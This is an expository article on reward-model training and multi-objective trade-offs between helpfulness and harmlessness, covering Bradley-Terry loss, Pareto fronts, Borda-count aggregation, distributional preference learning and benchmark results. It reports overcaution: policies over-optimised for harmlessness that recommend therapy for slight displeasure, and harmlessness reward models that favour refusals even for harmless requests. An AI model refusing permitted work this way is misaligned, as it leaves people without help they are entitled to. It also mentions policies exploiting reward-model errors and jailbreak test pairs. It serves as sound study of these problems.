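# Multi-objective search in reward model training and whether it exposes one-sided optimisation

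## What is a reward model, and what is a trade-off between objectives?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. It learns to make this estimate from human judgements. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

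People want a response to have several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and brevity. An objective is one of these qualities that developers score separately. One-sided optimisation occurs when training raises one objective while other qualities that matter fall or go unmeasured. Multi-objective search is one possible remedy. Ordinary training produces one solution for one fixed target, whereas in a multi-objective search developers produce several solutions that balance the objectives differently and compare them.

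### Training on human comparisons

RLHF has three steps, and the first is to collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people are asked to compare answers because they can tell which of two is better long before they can write the better one themselves. Preferences are also useful when there is no correct answer to check against, as there is for a maths problem. The format varies. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale without ties in its early work, and some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Almost everyone converts the judgements into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

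Next, developers fit the reward model to those pairs. Meta's researchers describe a common construction in *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on a family of chat models: start from a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a part that outputs one number. The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ at

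$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two responses score the same, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response leads by two points, the loss is 2.13, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score changes nothing. There is only one $r$, so if developers pool comparisons about helpfulness and harm, both kinds affect the same score.

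The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

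Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model before this step. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalised. The standard reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

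The penalty's practical effect is less clear. Meta's researchers set $\beta$ at 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for their larger ones, and found that the penalty helped against responses that score well with the reward model but poorly with human raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. In any case, the penalty depends only on distance, so a policy that drifts towards useful but dangerous answers is penalised as much as one that drifts equally far towards answers everybody likes.

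### Dominance, fronts and weighted sums

Suppose a team has trained five models and scored each from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The numbers are invented. The last two columns concern weighted sums, which are explained below.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Wins when the weight on helpfulness is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | above 0.75 |
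| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 | never |
| E | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.660 | below 0.26 |

Model C beats model D on both objectives, so someone who cares only about these two qualities has no reason to choose D. Under the usual definition, C Pareto-dominates D because it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. (*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the requirement of being better on at least one, which, taken literally, would make two identical models dominate each other.) The Pareto front is the set of options that no available alternative dominates, here A, B, C and E. Moving from one model on the front to another always makes one of the objectives worse, and this loss is called a trade-off.

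The front depends on which models are available. If the team trained a sixth model that scored 0.92 on helpfulness and 0.90 on harmlessness, it would dominate A, B and C, and the front would shrink to the new model and E. A front computed from a handful of models may therefore be a poor guide to what a better training run could achieve.

Most RLHF pipelines never compute a front. They turn the objectives into one number beforehand, a step called scalarisation, and the commonest rule is the weighted sum:

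$$s = w \cdot \text{helpfulness} + (1-w)\cdot\text{harmlessness}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

With equal weights, B wins. A wins when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, and when it is below 0.43, C wins, followed by E as the weight falls further. D never wins. A ranking by weighted sum does not reveal which models are on the front, because D scores higher than A at equal weights even though C dominates D and nothing dominates A. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that users seldom state weights such as $w$, and that it is hard to say in practice what being "0.6 helpful" and "0.4 safe" would imply. With the numbers chosen here, every model on the front wins under some weight, but weighted sums can miss parts of other fronts. Some searches therefore use Chebyshev scalarisation, which optimises the worst weighted objective.

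Researchers often compare sets of models by their hypervolume, which is the area of objective space (or the volume, with three or more objectives) that a set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, model A alone dominates a rectangle of 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. B adds a strip of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 above that rectangle, C adds 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, and E adds 0.40 × 0.07 = 0.028, for a total of 0.718. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside C's. The total depends on the reference point and on the scale of each score.

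A team that searches only for the most helpful model ends up with A. If somebody then measures harmlessness, the team learns that A scores 0.40, which may look bad, but not how much helpfulness it would have to give up for a better score. The team needs to find B as well to see that giving up 0.10 of helpfulness would raise harmlessness by 0.30. The open question is whether a search over several objectives reveals such hidden trade-offs in real reward models and in the policies trained on them.

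Agnihotri and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that one-sided training can result from the form of the data alone, without annotator noise or a shortage of examples. They replaced language with numbers between 0 and 1 and human taste with two known reward formulas, so that they could calculate the true Pareto front exactly. They then trained policies on simulated comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Policies trained on one formula's labels ignored the other formula. Keeping only the pairs on which both formulas agreed did not help, because the training data then contained no conflicts. Policies trained on labels from a weighted sum of the two formulas leaned towards that weighting. All of these policies missed large parts of the front. Maximising one reward while holding the other above a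 floor came much closer to the full front. The researchers built the experiment to motivate their own method, which uses floors of this kind.

### Three places where a trade-off can sit

When a team reports that helpfulness fell as harmlessness rose, the cause could be in the scorer, the responses or the policy. The symptom may look the same in each case, but each needs a different remedy.

A reward model gives each response a single score. If annotators compare two responses and prefer one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, the model gets one of those labels wrong whichever response it ranks higher. A bigger model or more data cannot change that. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request for an email address or similar private detail. A reward model trained for harmlessness gave a refusal the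 higher score, while one trained for helpfulness and one trained for both preferred the informative answer.

 The harmlessness model had treated the request as a violation of privacy.

Bai and colleagues had found a related conflict four years earlier. They collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better response. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. The team trained reward models, which it called preference models, on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. A model trained on one set alone did far worse than chance on the other. It systematically picked the wrong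 response, whereas a model that had learned nothing about the other objective would have been right half the time.

Training on mixed data largely fixed this, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Each comparison in this data has a single label, so the reward model is not trained on contradictory labels for the same pair. They suggest that the model may learn to recognise the kind of conversation and score accordingly, and that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, much of the conflict they measured came from limited capacity, and a single scoring function could satisfy nearly all the labels.

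A trade-off can also exist between the responses themselves, even if each objective is scored perfectly. Meta's researchers give the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb, which could count as helpful but are plainly unsafe. No answer to that request is both safe and what the user asked for. Some apparent trade-offs, however, arise only because nobody has thought of a better answer. Bai and colleagues contrast a flat refusal with the response of a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. This response may be no more dangerous than the refusal and much more useful, in which case it dominates the refusal.

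The remaining possibility is that training fails to produce a policy that gives good answers, even when such answers exist and the scorer rewards them. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range, so the researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, and because crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful responses, the data contained little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved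 the problem, which suggests that the training mix had caused a good part of it.

The policy's capacity matters too. In the same experiments, RLHF lowered small models' scores on a range of standard language benchmarks. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it included some. A team that tested only small models would have reported a trade-off between alignment training and general ability that the larger models did not show.

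A search over reward models can uncover a conflict among the labels, but someone still has to train a policy to see how it behaves. If the search is over policies instead, any faults in the scorer will affect the results.

### From one reward model to two

Bai and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had explicitly studied the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness before. They pooled the data for both and trained one reward model on it. This worked reasonably well. The follow-up paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that policies trained on both kinds of feedback were significantly more harmless than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

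A year later, Meta instead trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Its researchers cited Anthropic's finding and argued that a single model would have to judge responses and also tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with the human choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on the safety test set, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, so these gaps probably understate how far the two objectives diverge.

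Meta's researchers then had to combine the two scores to train the policy. If a prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score fell below 0.15, the policy received the safety score as its reward. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses that this threshold flagged were unsafe, and it caught 55% of the unsafe ones. This rule is still a scalarisation, though an unusual one, because it gives each response a single number. Meta could measure the two objectives separately, but it fixed the rule for balancing them before the policy began to learn.

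## How can a single reward hide a conflict between objectives?

Suppose 100 judges compare two replies to a risky request, a full answer and a refusal. Sixty of them would always prefer the full answer and forty would always prefer the refusal. If each judge labels the pair once and $g$ is the full answer's lead in score, Bradley–Terry training minimises

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(g)\;-\;0.4\,\log\sigma(-g).$$

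The minimum lies where $\sigma(g)=0.6$, so the reward model learns a lead of $g=\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$.

Now suppose there are no camps, and every judge finds the choice close and picks the full answer with probability 0.6. The full answer's expected share of labels is the same as before, so the loss and the learned score gap are too. A score gap of 0.405 can therefore result from either a firm disagreement between camps or a mild preference that every judge shares.

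Training the policy can turn this modest gap into a large one. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reference policy gives both replies equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the full answer 58 times as likely as the other reply. Real training runs may stop well short of that optimum, but they shift the policy in the same direction. This happens whether the other 40% of labels came from hesitation or from people who firmly objected.

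Asking each judge twice would separate the two cases. A judge's two answers would always match in the divided group, but would match only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$) in the undivided group if the answers are independent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not generally reveal which response has the higher average reward across different types of people. Most practical estimators also cannot recover how much those rewards vary between people, but linking pairs of labels from the same person makes it possible to estimate that variation.

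### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. In the example above, the hidden context is the camp a judge belongs to. When developers pool comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, it is the objective the annotator had in mind. The term also covers ordinary human inconsistency and facts that only the annotator can see. Lambert adds that a reward model compresses the effects of the annotator's culture and the labelling interface into the same single number.

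A reward model that cannot see the context has to combine the labels somehow. One might hope that it ranks responses by average utility, meaning how much each judge values a response, averaged over the judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks them by Borda count instead, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all responses:

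$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins, counted as one half when $a$ meets itself.

The result follows from the training loss. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero, which (leaving out regularisation) gives

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)\qquad\text{for every }a.$$

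The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number in the data. A response with more wins needs a higher score to make the two sides equal, regardless of who supplied the wins or why. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any score, and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives a version that allows some responses to appear more often than others.

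The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are only two responses, but not necessarily when there are three. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red comes first with seven pairwise wins, against six for blue and two for green, although three of the five people like blue best. People can also benefit from lying under Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three blue supporters falsely put red last, red drops to four wins and blue comes first.

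Borda count can also reverse the order of average utility when majorities and averages agree about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of judges, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of judges, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

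Option a beats option b in 60% of comparisons and has more than twice b's average utility. But a beats option c only 60% of the time, while b beats c 90% of the time. Because of those extra wins, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these win rates scores b about 0.15 points above a. It therefore predicts that a loses to b 54% of the time, although a wins 60% of their comparisons in the data.

### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

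Siththaranjan and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a company whose chatbot helps American school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

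In an invented example, 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2. The labels still split 80 to 20 against it, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it $\ln 4 = 1.39$ points lower. If the other 20% gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility, but the gap in scores would be the same because a label records only which answer someone preferred, not by how much.

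Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with an identity. A response's Borda count equals its average percentile across hidden contexts, where each percentile ranks the response's utility among all responses under the same context. If utilities follow a bell curve, moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it gains 34 percentile points, whereas moving from two standard deviations above to three gains only about two. The same flattening happens at the bottom, so an answer that a judge considers catastrophic may count little more heavily against the policy than one the judge considers merely bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not call this a defect in every case, since a rule that gave extreme utilities full weight could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

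No algorithm can recover average utility from such comparisons in every case. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer b is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Half the judges prefer b in both populations, so the labels are identical, and whichever answer an algorithm ranks first is wrong for one of the populations.

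This argument assumes that each judge always picks the answer they value more. If judges waver over close calls, the labels carry some information about strength of preference, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this is not enough to guarantee the best achievable average utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between that best average and what a method delivers. If people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average, however many people take part. When choices are very reliable, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the lowest any method can achieve, and it can become far worse once a KL limit ties the policy to its reference. These worst-case bounds do not indicate how often real populations come near them.

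### Predicting a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for a bell curve. In the other, it spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values. For the bell-curve version, the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

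$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the training loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. The spread stands for variation caused by hidden context and is meant to remain even with unlimited data.

DPL cannot estimate the spread from one pair of responses. A 60–40 split implies a gap in means of 0.25 times the combined standard deviation, so a small gap with a small spread fits as well as a large gap with a large spread. DPL has to infer the spread from many pairs, for example from a response that sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones. Even then, a wide spread may come from careless labelling as well as from a conflict between objectives.

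To test a whole dataset for hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. A lower value points to more hidden context. Developers can also use the distribution cautiously by ranking responses on a low quantile instead of the mean, so that a response with a high mean but a wide spread loses its advantage.

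### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, on the helpfulness labels alone, the harmlessness labels alone, and both together.

In the original data, a model trained on both sets could infer the objective from the kind of prompt, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the objective is hidden, but in a dataset altered to hide it.

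The safety test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply, taken from ChatGPT and Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model's scores match the human choices on the helpfulness test set.

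| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell-curve DPL, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell-curve DPL, ranked by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value DPL, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value DPL, ranked by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

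The ordinary model trained on both kinds of label scored only 4.4 points below the specialist on helpfulness, yet it preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since ranking by the mean gave slightly worse jailbreak rates than ordinary training. The improvement came from ranking by the 1% quantile, which in the ten-value version cut the number of failures from about 47 pairs to 25. In one pair, about tools for cutting down a stop sign, the bell-curve model gave the harmful reply a higher mean and a wider spread than the refusal, so ranking by the low quantile put the refusal first.

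The $r^2$ test also detected the mixture. In the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-value version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, the test has no fixed threshold and needs a comparison run. It also does not show which objective suffers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so the jailbreak rates describe how the models rank pre-written replies.

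### Do the methods find real disagreement?

The hidden context in that experiment was planted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead examined disagreements among real annotators in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after the researchers excluded cases with only ties or slight preferences. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Annotator error was a less common cause, so treating the minority's labels as noise would discard many real preferences.

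A reward model should at least give a smaller score gap to a pair of responses that divides annotators than to one they agree on. The ordinary reward models in this study mostly failed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. They then measured how well each model's output distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The bell-curve version of DPL scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted the annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with about 65% and 68% for Bradley–Terry.

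Zhang and colleagues did better with a bell-curve model that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. It matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at identifying divided pairs. A model that predicted the full spread of 1-to-5 ratings on HelpSteer2 reached 0.65. Both models are still far from reliable detectors, and the gains depended on richer labels than a choice between two responses.

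A bell curve also has only one peak, so it represents two opposed groups poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports on a newer kind of model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often on examples where human ratings diverged more. This is a correlation over groups of examples, and it does not establish that each peak corresponds to an objective.

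### When is one score enough?

Defenders of the single score can argue that any policy must make one choice, so somebody has to combine the objectives, and that combining them does little harm if they mostly agree. Part of this argument has good support. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks one response above another if every hidden context does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that ordinary preference learning recovers the order of average utility when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. That condition may describe tired or hasty annotators, but it fits risky requests badly because the disagreement there is concentrated on the answers that comply.

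Shirali and colleagues tested ordinary reward learning on simulated users with conflicting preferences. They relabelled chatbot data for three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively, and gave each comparison a label from a random type. The reward model still agreed with the average reward of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs, and training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. So a single score can be a good summary even when people want different things. However, these percentages give every pair equal weight, and the jailbreak results show that a reward model can do tolerably on ordinary requests but badly on the few where a mistake is dangerous.

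The other condition, a deliberate choice of rule, can be hard to meet. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Under one such rule, Borda count, the ranking can depend on which responses are in the dataset. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much each political group valued each answer option, then varied how often the options were compared with one another. With preferences held fixed, this could change the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions and the top option in 136.

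Developers who want average utility instead could train a reward model for each type of user, or for each objective, and average the scores using weights they can defend. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that comparisons alone can support. Adding ten points to every score in one group doesn't change that group's choices but can change which group is worst off, so a rule that protects the worst-off group needs some other way to put the scores on a common scale. Chebyshev scalarisation of separately learned rewards would have the same problem.

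Even a deliberately chosen average reduces the separate scores to one number. With equal weights, a response that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness gets the same 0.5 as one that scores 0.5 on both. That may be acceptable for choosing between responses, but a developer who wants to know whether training has sacrificed harmlessness needs to keep the separate scores.

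## What do reward models trained on separate objectives show?

One way to keep the scores separate is to train one reward model on each objective and another on all the data, then compare them. Tanwar and Atanasova did this with Bai and colleagues' comparisons, which Anthropic released in separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They used six small pretrained language models, or backbones: SmolLM2 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the small, medium and large versions of the 2019 GPT-2 family. On each backbone, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a combined model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using three random seeds for each, which produced 54 reward models in total.

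The tests come from the public benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In each item, the reward model scores a good response and one or more worse ones, and it passes if the good response scores highest. Tanwar and Atanasova sorted the tests into 17 helpfulness tasks (such as chat, mathematics and instruction following) and 8 harmlessness tasks.

### Specialists that fail in opposite directions

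The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over backbones and seeds. Each of these tests offers two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | The better response | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | comes from a much stronger chatbot | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | follows the instruction, where the other fits a similar one | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
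| XSTest, should respond | answers a harmless request that sounds dangerous | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | refuses | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Refusals, dangerous | refuses | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Do Not Answer | refuses | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |

On XSTest requests that should be answered, the harmlessness model was right 5.76% of the time. It had learned to score refusals above answers almost regardless of the request. The helpfulness model had the opposite bias. On dangerous requests, it preferred the refusal in about one case in 500. A team that tested the harmlessness model only on requests it should refuse would see an average of 96% over five tests and might conclude that it had an excellent safety scorer. A single test of the neglected objective is enough to reveal this one-sided optimisation.

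Tanwar and Atanasova suggest, based on the LLMBar result, that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that are only superficially helpful. But the harmlessness model scored the weaker chatbot's answer higher in 82% of the AlpacaEval pairs. A model that gave polished, forthcoming answers lower scores would do well on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and badly on AlpacaEval, without being any better at checking whether a response follows the instruction. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the worse answer isn't made to look superficially better, the harmlessness model scored 44%.

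### How much does the combined model lose?

The combined model often does worse than the specialists, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training makes the objectives interfere. There is little sign of interference on the helpfulness tasks, where the combined model averaged 50.3% and the helpfulness model 51.3%. The combined model was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval Easy.

The combined model did worse on the harmlessness tasks, averaging 60.6% against the harmlessness model's 70.8%. However, five of these eight tests reward refusing, only two reward answering, and one mixes requests that should be refused with requests that should be answered, so the average favours a model that refuses everything. XSTest allows a fairer comparison because it includes both kinds of request. If both halves count equally, the harmlessness model scores 52% and the helpfulness model 51%, not much better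 than chance at telling the two kinds apart. The combined model scores 75%.

Each specialist beats the combined model on only one half of XSTest, and the combined model is a much better compromise than any mixture of the two. If a team chose between the specialists at random for each prompt, using the helpfulness model 68% of the time, it would match the combined model's 63.9% on requests that deserve an answer. But it would get only 39.5% of the refusals right, compared with 86.1% for the combined model.

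The combined model leans towards helpfulness on the harder safety tests, such as Do Not Answer, and the data mix is an obvious possible cause. The training set has about 161,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's public release contains nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness one. Unlike Bai and colleagues, Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary this ratio, so their results cannot show whether the lean comes from a conflict between the objectives or from having fewer harmlessness comparisons. Training on equal numbers of each would have helped to separate these explanations.

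The mix cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every backbone was trained on the same data and the losses varied widely between backbones. The validation columns in the next table give accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind each model was trained on. The figures for the two specialists are averaged.

| Backbone | Validation, specialists | Validation, combined | Harmlessness tasks, harmlessness model | Harmlessness tasks, combined |
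|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.5 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 50.7 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.5 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 62.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 58.9 |

As the SmolLM2 backbone grows, the validation accuracy lost by combining the objectives falls from six points to one, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in much larger models. GPT-2 large goes against this trend by losing more than GPT-2 medium, but results for its combined model also varied far more across seeds than those for any other backbone. One plausible explanation is that a small model lacks the capacity to learn both objectives and favours the one that supplies most of its data.

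The conflict remains in the 1.7-billion-parameter row, although the averages of the combined and harmlessness models differ by only 0.4 points. The combined model scored 69% on dangerous requests and 41% on Do Not Answer, while the harmlessness model scored almost 100% and 92%. The combined model made up the difference on requests that deserve an answer, leading by 56 points in one test and 64 in the other. Averaging the tests is itself a weighted sum, and here it hides the trade-off that the experiment was designed to measure.

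It is hard to say how far these results extend to the reward models that companies now use. Tanwar and Atanasova retrained every parameter to study the neurons afterwards, which limited the size of the models they could train. Their experiment is good evidence that one-sided labels produce a one-sided scorer, but weak evidence about how much a large modern reward model loses by learning both objectives. The SmolLM2 results suggest that the loss may be small. They did not use any of the 54 models to train a policy.

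### Retention needs a baseline

Tanwar and Atanasova also propose a measure of what survives joint training, called behavioural retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpfulness model, the harmlessness model and the combined model get right. Then

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{HS}\cap(C_H\cup C_S)|}{|C_H\cup C_S|}.$$

In words, it is the share of items that the combined model gets right among those that at least one specialist gets right. It averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova call these values low and take them as evidence that specialist behaviour is lost.

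Whether retention is low depends on what guessing would produce. If three scorers guess independently between two responses, at least one of the two "specialists" is right 75% of the time, and the third scorer, which represents the combined model, is right in half of those cases. Guessing alone therefore gives a retention of 0.5. More generally, if the combined model's successes are unrelated to the specialists', retention equals the combined model's accuracy. Some of the tests offer more than two responses, and guessing on those would give less than 0.5.

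The other end of the scale is just as misleading. Where the specialists disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, so the pair counts in the denominator. To reach a retention of 1, the combined model would have to side with the correct specialist every time. On the safety tests the specialists disagree about nearly everything, so almost every item counts and retention is again close to accuracy:

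| Test | Retention | Combined model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 0.864 | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 0.677 | 63.9% |
| Refusals, dangerous | 0.426 | 41.6% |
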